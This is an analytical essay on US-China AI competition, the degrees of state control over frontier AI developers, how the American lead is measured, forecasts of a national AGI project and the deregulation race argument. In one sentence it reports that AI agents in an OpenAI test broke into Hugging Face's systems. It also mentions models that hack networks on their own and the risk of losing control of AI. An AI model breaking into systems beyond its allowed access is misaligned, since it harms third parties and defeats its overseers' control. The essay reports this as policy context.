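# Great-power competition, government oversight of AI companies, and the pace of frontier AI

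## What government oversight of an AI company means and how progress is measured

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from a small number of *frontier developers*, companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Nearly all of these companies are in the United States or China. Both governments expect these systems to matter for their armies and economies, and each compares its companies' work with the other country's. People disagree about how far a government should intervene in the companies under its jurisdiction, and about how intervention affects the speed of technical progress.

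In the United States, the government means chiefly the White House, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. The leading American developers are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with Meta and xAI some way behind. In China, the state and the ruling Communist Party deal with developers that include Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax.

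AI companies have most of the money and knowledge. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion that Washington put into AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of American private investment in 2024. The first figure leaves out defence research, so the true difference is somewhat smaller. Still, public money does not drive AI as it drove earlier technologies behind American power, such as nuclear physics and the internet. Segal adds that the laboratories understand their systems better than regulators do. He also thinks that the party commands companies in China, even when their interests conflict, while the United States has no settled balance between the firms and the state.

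### Five degrees of state involvement

State oversight means any government power to see, permit or direct what a frontier developer does, or to own or run the developer. These are five degrees of involvement, and each has an example in older industries.

The mildest form of oversight is visibility. The government learns what a company is doing through reports and tests, but this alone does not let it stop the company. Large American banks, for example, file quarterly accounts with their regulators and undergo regular stress tests by the Federal Reserve. The closest equivalent in AI is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI works directly with developers to test leading systems and fix weaknesses before wide use. The line between visibility and stronger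 oversight is not sharp, since a bank that does badly in the stress test must hold more capital.

Permission means the company may not act without a licence. In the United States, a new airliner design cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it. The agency can also ground planes already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

Direction means that a government decides what a company makes, for whom, or in what order. It can do this through contract terms or, in the United States, through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority and gather information from industry. In 2020 the Trump administration used the act to have General Motors build ventilators. General Motors is also an example of government ownership. The Treasury held about 60 percent of its shares after its 2009 bankruptcy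 and sold the last of them in 2013.

The furthest degree of oversight is operation, in which the government runs the companies itself. President Wilson took over the US railways in December 1917, and the federal government ran them as one system until March 1920. The AI equivalent would be a *national project*, a single state-led programme that takes over or merges frontier development. Under *soft nationalization*, the government's control grows through rules, contracts, access or shares, but the company stays formally private.

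A government need not move through the five in order. It can direct a company before owning it, as the Obama administration did in March 2009 when, as General Motors' lender, it pushed out the chief executive months before the Treasury owned most of the company. A government can also own shares in a company and leave the management alone.

### Training a model and releasing it

A model is a very long list of numbers, called *weights*. During training, computers run the model on data, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. *Compute* is the processing power used to train the model and to run it afterwards. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs and capabilities of AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it marks this figure as speculative. It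 estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, roughly one-sixteenth as many.

The United States has its clearest advantage in compute. According to Segal, it had about 75 percent of the world's AI chip cluster performance as of May 2025, and China had 15 percent. The advantage matters less than those shares suggest because methods also improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute a developer needs to reach the same level of capability falls around sixfold each year. A follower with fewer chips can therefore reach last year's level with much less compute than it took then, while the leader uses its larger stock of chips to go further.

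A government can count chips or block their export because they are bulky. A model's weights, however, are files, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying for its training.

Release is a separate decision from training. A developer can keep the weights private and let customers send requests to its own machines (a *closed* model), or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, change and run (an *open-weight* model). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that open-weight models have real benefits, since users can run them privately, adapt them, and rely on a version that no provider can withdraw. But the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and tighten its safeguards, whereas users of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX after two crashes, but nobody can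 recall every copy of a dangerous open-weight model, so requiring permission is useful only before release.

The gap between training and release also creates two frontiers. The *internal frontier* is the best model a developer has in its own laboratory, and the *public frontier* is the best model outsiders can use. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition. A pre-release review, in which a government tests a model before the developer offers it to customers, directly affects the public frontier. It may not affect the internal one, since the developer can go on training while the testers work. Limits on compute affect the internal frontier first and the public frontier later.

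### The yardstick

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers test models, stop distinguishing between models once several score near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining at least four scores per model from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* explains. Roughly, the method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best fit all the scores at once, so that even two models with no test in common can be placed on one scale. The scale's units are arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

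GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126. In Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, the highest score is 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the highest Chinese score is 157.3, for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The uncertainty is about three points either way, so the two models' ranges overlap slightly.

The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from roughly 8 before then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. The newer fit, on the September 2026 data, gives 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Both estimates put recent progress at a little over one point a month.

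If the frontier's score rises along a line of known slope, we can define precisely what it means for a government to slow AI down. Suppose the score after *t* years is C₀ + 15*t*. A *level shift* is a single delay of *d* years, which changes the score to C₀ + 15(*t* − *d*). From then on, the frontier stays 15*d* points below its old path. A *rate change* is a change in the slope itself, such as a drop from 15 to 12. The shortfall is then 3*t*, which grows from three points after one year to fifteen after five, when the frontier is a full year behind.

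The same testing rule can either set the public frontier back once or slow its pace, depending on whether developers can work on the next model during the review. Suppose the frontier advances 15 points a year, with a new generation every six months, and a government takes three months to test each model before sale. If the developer trains the next model during the review, each model reaches customers three months late, but the delays do not accumulate, and the public frontier stays just under four points below where it would otherwise have been. If the developer cannot start the next model until the review ends, because it needs the revenue or the government's consent, the cycle stretches from six months to nine and the pace falls from 15 points a year to 10.

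Reasoning models caused both an upward shift in the frontier and a faster rate of progress. Epoch's trend line for them begins at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when the line for older models stood at about 132.6, so the frontier jumped by nearly five points. The line for reasoning models is also steeper, and by the end of February 2025 the gap had grown to more than eight points. An effect of that size shows up quickly, but a modest one would take longer to detect. Epoch's 90 percent band for the next frontier model reaches about three points below the trend, so a slowdown from 15 to 12 points a year could stay within it for about a year.

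### How far ahead the United States is

A *lead* is the number of months by which one country's best models are ahead of another's on a stated measure. People often quote a figure without the measure. Three figures for the American lead are widely used. One comes from Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson at Epoch, one from AISI's cyber tests, and one from David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", as reported by Moriarty (2026) in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Epoch has also compared the two countries directly, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry.

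| Source | Date | Who trails whom | Measure | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | data to December 2025 | Chinese models behind American | ECI | 7 on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | 29 May 2026 | open-weight models behind closed | ECI | 4 |
| Sacks, in Moriarty | 8 June 2026 | China behind the United States | AI as a whole | 6 to 9 |
| AISI | summer 2026 | open-weight models behind closed | cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
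| Epoch AI | 16 October 2026 | open-weight models behind closed | cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 |

Three of the five rows do not compare countries. Comparisons between open and closed models have been used as a stand-in for comparisons between China and America because, as Epoch AI observes, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American models are closed. The match is imperfect, since Alibaba offers some Qwen models only through paid access, and OpenAI and Google have each released the weights of some of their models.

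The four-month figure also depends on a generous rule. Edwards and Emberson count an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. When they instead require a higher central score, their estimate becomes six months. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged 8 points from January to May 2026, which is more than six months at 15 points a year.

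The timing of releases also affects the measured lag. New models arrive weeks or months apart, so an analyst must either match the lagging model to the next model above or below it, which errs in one direction or the other, or compare smoothed trend lines, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The effect is large enough that an official could get a small or large number by choosing which week to measure. Applying Epoch's rule for comparing countries to the scores of September 2026 gives a lag of seven months on 15 July, when the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at a level the American frontier had passed in December. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, at a level the American frontier had passed in early March, and the lag fell to a little over four months. By 1 September, with no better Chinese model in the table, it had risen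 to almost six months.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 performed about as well as closed models four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. One of these attacks was a 32-step break-in to a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the result from the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than short tasks, and it warns against applying either result to other capabilities. In AISI's internal tests, the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

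GLM-5.2 is a useful check on these measurements because several people have estimated how far behind it is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a different composite from the ECI. On the ECI, by the country rule, it was between six and seven months behind at release. The estimates differ by about a factor of two, which can happen without an error in either one.

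A model's cyber skill can differ from its general capability. Kimi K3 is the strongest Chinese model on the ECI, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks in a joint British and American government evaluation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* places Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, about seven months ahead of trend on a cyber-only index, but the general table of September 2026 has no score for it.

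Most of the known biases make the lead look too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Sacks's claim of six to nine months is consistent with that correction. But he is a former official arguing that overregulation could make America lose its lead, so his claim should not count as an independent measurement.

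All the measured estimates cover only the public frontier. The lead inside the laboratories is larger than any figure in the table if American developers hold back more, or for longer, than Chinese developers do, and smaller if the reverse is true. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, and a government can tell only for the companies it has visibility into.

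## The argument that rivalry brings AI companies under state control

The US government can learn its companies' real lead over China's only by looking inside their laboratories. Some writers on AI and security expect it to go on from looking to controlling. Their argument has four premises:

1. Frontier AI affects the military balance between states.
2. Private companies hold it.
3. States do not leave capabilities of this kind in private hands.
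4. A rival's progress, or a rival's theft, makes the matter urgent.

If all four are true, the state will take control of the frontier developers, whatever its officials think about free markets.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, because private investment in American AI far exceeds federal research spending. The first premise was easier to doubt in 2024 than it is now. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes reports, out by early June 2026, that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

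The evidence for the fourth premise is uneven. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a paper on how Washington might set up and secure a state programme, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. That is a judgement of likelihood, and a sceptic would want named cases. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made the narrower finding in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Extraction usually means training one model on another's answers, which a customer can do without copying any weights.

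Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, partly because "private hands" is ambiguous. A state might insist on owning a dangerous capability, or it might let a company own it and insist only on deciding who uses it. Predicting a national project requires something close to the first reading, while the second is enough to predict soft nationalization.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) accept the argument as a forecast but dislike where it leads. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI soon. They have seen no credible account of how light-touch regulation could last, because they expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance. Yet they think an American national project would carry a high risk of war, loss of control over the AI and lasting authoritarian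 rule. They would prefer an international halt, which would give a state unwilling to leave AI in private hands an alternative to a national project.

### A national project by 2028

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a national project in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Its fourth part, *The Project*, predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of mental work. Aschenbrenner stresses that he is predicting the project, and says he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry.

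Aschenbrenner expects opinion in Washington to move slowly and then very fast, as it did in the spring of 2020. In late February, few officials took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. The atomic bomb had a similar start. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, but the committee that followed gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, after months of waiting, and the full effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the turn on AI around 2026 or 2027, after the first frightening demonstrations, such as a model that hacks critical systems by itself.

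The project he describes would not require a formal takeover. The companies might "voluntarily" merge their efforts, or form a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government, and deal with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Congress would pay for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He notes that this would leave an unprecedented amount in private hands for a weapon of mass destruction.

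He gives several reasons why the state must be involved, including the need for a lawful chain of command over something so powerful, but he thinks security alone might be reason enough. If stealing model weights became the top priority of Chinese intelligence, a private company probably could not stop it. Protection would require strict staff vetting, constant monitoring and physical defence of the data centres, and only a government can provide some of that. He considers it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories will trigger the project.

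Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners approved the report. One of them, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that he thinks it is critical for the United States to move first.

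The Commission's proposal is milder than its name suggests. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund those contracts. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American system for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. Neither measure would transfer a company or a model to the state. The original Manhattan Project owned its factories and its product, whereas the Commission's version would make the government a very large customer with priority over other buyers.

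### Control by accumulation

In "Soft Nationalization" (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expect the US government to add powers over AI companies one at a time as security worries grow, rather than through a single project, and to stop when it has enough. They list thirteen kinds of control, most of which have a precedent in another industry. The government could station permanent liaisons in the laboratories, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. It could also require approval for large training runs, make companies vet their customers, or take a special share that carries a veto.

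Their main reasons are that a government can keep a model from China, or use it for cyber defence, without running a consumer chatbot business, and that a takeover would disrupt companies central to the economy. They still consider full nationalization possible as a last resort. In their only scenario where the government buys a company outright, set in 2035, it buys a biotechnology startup whose AI makes it easy to design targeted viruses.

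The Cairo Review article, from June 2026, describes government control increasing in stages. In the first stage, which it considers under way, the government gains visibility through reports, model tests and disclosure of large compute clusters. The second stage is conditional permission, under which officials have a say over certain training runs, releases and users. In the third, operational integration, companies build classified versions of their models and the government directs some of their capacity. The article treats outright nationalization as a serious option only if these arrangements fail or a crisis occurs.

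The article also names four triggers that could push Washington towards the third stage or past it:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold, for instance in cyber operations or biology, especially if its own developer calls general release unsafe.
- Officials learn of a major training run or a jump in capability too late, or cannot evaluate it independently.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access.
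- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

Mythos, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, looks to the author like an early case of the first. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, over whether a supplier may forbid certain military uses, shows how the third could arise. The fourth has not clearly occurred, though the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July came closest, temporarily narrowing the measured American lead.

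Some people in Congress have considered the last stage. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Cairo Review article treats this as an early sign of contingency planning. The draft wording isn't binding, but it shows that the idea has spread from online essays to legislative staff.

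### The 2024 forecasts in December 2026

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared *Situational Awareness* with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure claims he examined had come true, had gained support or were on course. Most of the political claims had not been borne out or had been contradicted by events. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2028 or later.

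The government has taken further steps since then, but almost none of them compel companies to do anything. An executive order in June rejected licensing and set up a voluntary process for developers to give officials access to a model for 30 days before release. The same month, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump also spoke in favour of a public "partnership" in the AI companies.

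In September the companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. They have promised to hire their auditors by the end of the year and want an independent committee to begin meeting by 31 January 2027, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports. On 4 October Trump created an AI "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Within two weeks it had told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Congress has done less. It passed no new AI law in the eleven weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call for oversight in mid-September, according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

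| Lever | Who expected it | What had happened | Evidence to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and tests | Cheng and Katzke; Cairo Review | Voluntary tests; the new Force tells developers to report incidents | Oct. 2026 |
| Permission to release | Cheng and Katzke; Cairo Review | No licensing; one temporary restriction | June 2026 |
| Classified and defence work | All | Already in use, and growing | June 2026 |
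| Defense Production Act behind a national project | USCC, through the DX rating | Not used for this | May 2026 |
| Government shares in developers | Cheng and Katzke | Trump in favour; early talks | June 2026 |
| Merger of leading developers | Aschenbrenner | None | Dec. 2026 |
| Trillions from Congress | Aschenbrenner | None | Dec. 2026 |

The forecast that government levers would accumulate fits these rows better than the forecast of a national project. But it was the safer forecast, and most of the levers in use are among the weakest or depend on the companies' consent. The government has also given up levers. A 2023 Biden order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large compute clusters, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Dubach adds that export controls, which Aschenbrenner wanted tightened, have loosened.

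Aschenbrenner expected frightened officials to act and companies to go along with them. He was nearly right about the mood but has so far been wrong about who would act on it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei suggested that the government should have authority to block training runs and releases. Trump, according to iDNES.cz, does not share the fear of losing control and opposes slowing AI down.

### What states did with earlier technologies

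The third premise is about how states behave, so it can be tested against history. Grogan (2026) asserts it in its strongest form in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a single-author preprint, writing that AI is coming under government authority "like every dual-use technology that has altered the calculus of state power". History contains several counterexamples, any one of which refutes this universal claim.

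People who expect a takeover most often cite atomic energy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all fissile material and the plants that made it, nobody could patent an atomic weapon, and information about weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it. Congress did not let private companies own reactors until 1954, and then only under licence. But the army had built the industry during the war with public money, and the main dispute in 1946 was over whether soldiers or civilians should run it. Congress was keeping a capability the government already had, whereas with AI it would have to take one away from private owners.

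President Wilson did seize the railways in late 1917, under a law that Congress had passed the year before. The competing lines could not coordinate war traffic, so freight cars were piling up on the way to the eastern ports. The government paid the owners rent based on their earnings over the previous three years, lost more than $1 billion on the arrangement, and returned the lines in 1920. Wilson wanted the railways to work as one system in the war, not to keep a dangerous technology out of private hands. His reason is close to Aschenbrenner's case for pooling chips and researchers, and the episode suggests that control taken for such a reason can end with the emergency.

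The state gave way on encryption. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a licence. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls but give the government spare keys. Almost nobody bought it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could get round the spare-key feature. A free encryption program called PGP had also spread abroad over the internet, and American companies complained of losing sales while foreign companies sold strong products. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that the export rules violated free speech when applied to a mathematician's source code. In January 2000 the government allowed the export of most consumer encryption after a single review.

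*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* lists more exceptions: electricity, explosives, steel, computing and the internet. All of them matter to armies, but the American government has remained mainly a customer for them. One can answer that none of these technologies gave a few companies something the state needed and could not get elsewhere. Frontier AI might, as long as the leading companies stay ahead.

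I think these cases differ less in the military value of the technology than in whether a government could physically keep hold of it. Uranium plants and railway lines stay where they are, but software can be copied. AI has elements of both. A government could take control of the chips, or of a closed model's weights while they are only on a company's own machines. But once a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, people can copy them, as they could encryption software in the 1990s. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a state that seized a model to keep its abilities exclusive might not hold that advantage for long.

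The strong form of the third premise is therefore false, but a weaker form still holds. States take control of a militarily important technology when they can contain it and private owners obstruct them, most readily in wartime.

### Objections to a takeover

The most practical objection is the price, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. Grogan puts Anthropic's valuation in February 2026 at $380 billion, more than seven times what the Treasury invested in General Motors, and Anthropic is only one of the companies the government would need. Google's AI laboratory is also part of a much bigger business, and separating the two would involve a long legal fight.

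A government can take control of a company without buying it outright. In September 2008 federal regulators took charge of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under a law only weeks old, and the Treasury received the right to nearly 80 percent of their shares for almost nothing. That was possible because both were failing. A frontier developer that runs out of money, or badly needs federal help with chips and power, could be in the same position, but a healthy one could demand full payment. Building new capacity might also cost less than buying companies. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a national project could expand training compute much faster than the current trend while using a smaller yearly share of national income than NASA did during the Apollo programme.

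A president who tried to take control of AI companies without Congress would face the precedent of the steel seizure case. In April 1952, with the Korean War going on and a strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. In June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so, despite the national emergency. Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and decided against it. In an opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's authority is greatest when he acts with the approval of Congress and weakest when he acts against its will.

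The case limits the president more than it limits the state. Truman had no statute authorizing him to seize the mills, as Wilson had for the railways, but Congress could authorize a takeover and pay for it. That makes a phrase in a senator's draft bill relevant. Existing law might also allow something similar in effect. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) raises the possibility that the president could use the Defense Production Act to control the supply of compute, and so stop frontier training outside a government project without seizing any company.

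Staff and investors are harder to take over than physical assets, such as the railway tracks that came under state control in 1917. AI researchers can resign, and investors who expect expropriation will stop putting in money. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that officials would have to pick which companies and methods to back, even though some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. It expects companies under political control to spend their effort on pleasing politicians.

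Aschenbrenner would presumably reply that his project needs a few hundred researchers and keeps the companies as contractors. People did move to the desert to build the atomic bomb, but they did so during a world war and without the pay that AI researchers can now get elsewhere. The Cairo Review article predicts instead that Washington will avoid the problem by treating AI developers as it treats arms makers, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reports and government priority in a crisis. The objection is therefore much stronger against a national project than against the government accumulating powers over private companies.

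Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons on which much of this reasoning depends. According to the Cairo Review article, he points out that people use his company's chips for video games, logistics and medical imaging, and says that he recommends them to his family but would not recommend atomic bombs to anyone. Huang has a financial interest in this view, since treating chips like bomb material would reduce Nvidia's sales. His argument is also only about chips, so someone could accept it and still worry about a model that breaks into networks.

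Aschenbrenner accepts that AI has civilian uses but thinks this makes little difference. Boeing built bombers with the military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner, and it is still allowed to sell stealth fighters only to the government. The accuracy of the nuclear comparison may also matter less than whether officials believe it. An article in the Cairo Review raises the concern that the heads of AI companies, by repeating the comparison, are helping to bring about the state control it implies.

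### What would count against each version

Aschenbrenner gave dates, so his version is easier to test. If AI agents are doing most software engineering at the end of 2028 and the leading developers are still separate companies with no joint government programme, he was wrong. If the agents are not that good by then, his technical forecast will have failed and his political forecast will remain untested. The political forecast could be tested earlier if China were proved to have stolen the weights of a leading American model. He thinks security might be sufficient reason for a government project, so it would count heavily against him if the government responded only with sanctions and stricter security rules. The House Homeland Security Committee's reaction to extraction, a much less serious loss, suggests that it would. The committee grouped its recommendations under headings such as building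 an American alternative, sharing threat information and imposing costs on those who extract, none of which mentions taking over developers.

The accumulation version risks being true whatever happens, because almost any new rule can count as a lever. Counting only powers that a company cannot refuse makes it testable. It then predicts that such powers grow after each serious incident and mostly stay. Repeals like that of January 2025 count against it, and so would another year or two of incidents that produced only voluntary accords. By the Cairo Review's own reading, the first trigger had arrived in early form by June 2026. Six months later, Congress had added no binding power. A sudden seizure that skipped the middle stages would also count against this version.

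A government takeover would not prove that rivalry had caused it, because people also want state control for other reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership because he thinks a few rich men should not control such a dangerous technology, and he would presumably want it even if China had no AI industry. Amodei asked for government power over training and releases because he feared that companies could lose control of their models. If rivalry is the main cause, new controls should follow Chinese advances and thefts more closely than they follow accidents in American laboratories.

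## The argument that rivalry keeps governments from regulating AI companies

Rivalry with China is also the most common reason Americans give for leaving AI companies alone. They argue that rules slow down the country that adopts them while its rival keeps advancing. A leading country that restrains its own developers would therefore lose the race, and losing would be worse than the risks the rules would have reduced.

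David Sacks made the argument on 27 January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 model had alarmed American investors. He wrote that President Trump had been right to rescind the Biden administration's AI order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added "Obviously not." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects this and many similar statements to refute them. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, wanted to "outrace" China in innovation and spare developers "European-style regulations". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation defended it on the same grounds. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law.

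Trump's January 2025 order set the goal of sustaining American "global AI dominance" and commissioned an AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July as *Winning the Race*. The plan told agencies to find rules they could repeal, and to consider a state's AI laws when handing out federal AI money. It also included some oversight, assigning CAISI to test frontier models for national-security risks.

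Trump wavered briefly in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that during a test its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the administration was then considering controls. By September Trump was opposing any slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that he called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy".

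The argument is also useful to the companies. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The companies' interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it could still be right. The government's conduct is harder to reconcile with the argument. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Defenders of such sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. But an official who thought every month of America's lead was decisive would be unlikely to sell China the input it most lacks.

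### A two-country payoff table

Suppose the United States and China each choose once whether to regulate their developers or race. A country that races while the other regulates gains 3 points from being ahead, and the other loses 3 from being behind. Each country that races also does 2 points of damage to itself and 2 to the other, through accidents, misuse and dangerous models that spread across borders. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

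| | China regulates | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States regulates** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **United States races** | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

If China regulates, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by regulating. If China races, the United States gets −4 by racing and −5 by regulating. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get −4 each, although each would get 0 if both regulated.

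Racing is the better choice here even if China regulates, so the result doesn't depend on Sacks's remark that China would obviously not restrain itself. It depends on the advantage over the rival (3) being larger than the damage a country does to itself by racing (2). If that damage were 4, regulating would be better whatever China did. It would yield 0 rather than −1 if China regulated, and −7 rather than −8 if China raced.

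The remark is crucial in another version, where being ahead is worth only 1 and being behind is still worth −3. A government might assign these values if it feared domination more than it wanted to dominate. With the damage back at 2, racing against a restrained China gives −1, which is worse than the 0 from regulating, but racing against a racing China is still better than regulating. Each country should then do whatever it expects the other to do. A treaty that both could verify would end this race without either changing its aims.

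Deregulation is therefore each side's best choice only if the rules slow development appreciably, the added speed brings an advantage that lasts long enough to matter, and that advantage outweighs the risk that side creates for itself. The table also simplifies by giving each side a single all-or-nothing choice. Real governments choose how much to regulate and can respond later to what the other side does.

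### Abiri's reply

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and judges it by its own standard, national security. He argues that it depends on roughly the three conditions above all being true. He disputes each of them, though refuting one would be enough.

He cites narrowing gaps on benchmarks as evidence that leads do not last. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, published weights and researchers who change employers.

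The MMLU figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the leading models were by then close to the maximum score. On the broader ECI, Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. Abiri has good evidence that a given capability does not stay exclusive for long, but a follower can match every American model within months and still never catch up with the newest one. Staying months ahead may be enough to win if what matters is reaching some decisive capability first.

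His evidence that regulation need not slow companies comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let firms try out products under supervision, and the firms got authorization 40 percent faster than usual. In the United States, the median review of a new drug took 26.6 months before a 1992 law let the regulator charge companies for reviews, and 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. These cases show that reviews can be run faster, but they don't compare having a review with having none, as the race argument does.

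The example closest to frontier AI is China, which has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. Abiri reports that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months, so Sacks was wrong to suggest that China would not restrain its companies at all. But six months is also about the whole American lead, so a badly designed review could set American companies back as much as the race argument's supporters fear.

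Abiri's argument is stronger for the rules that American states have actually passed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the biggest developers to disclose the internal document that sets out what their models may and may not do. Since that document already exists, publishing it can hardly delay a company by months.

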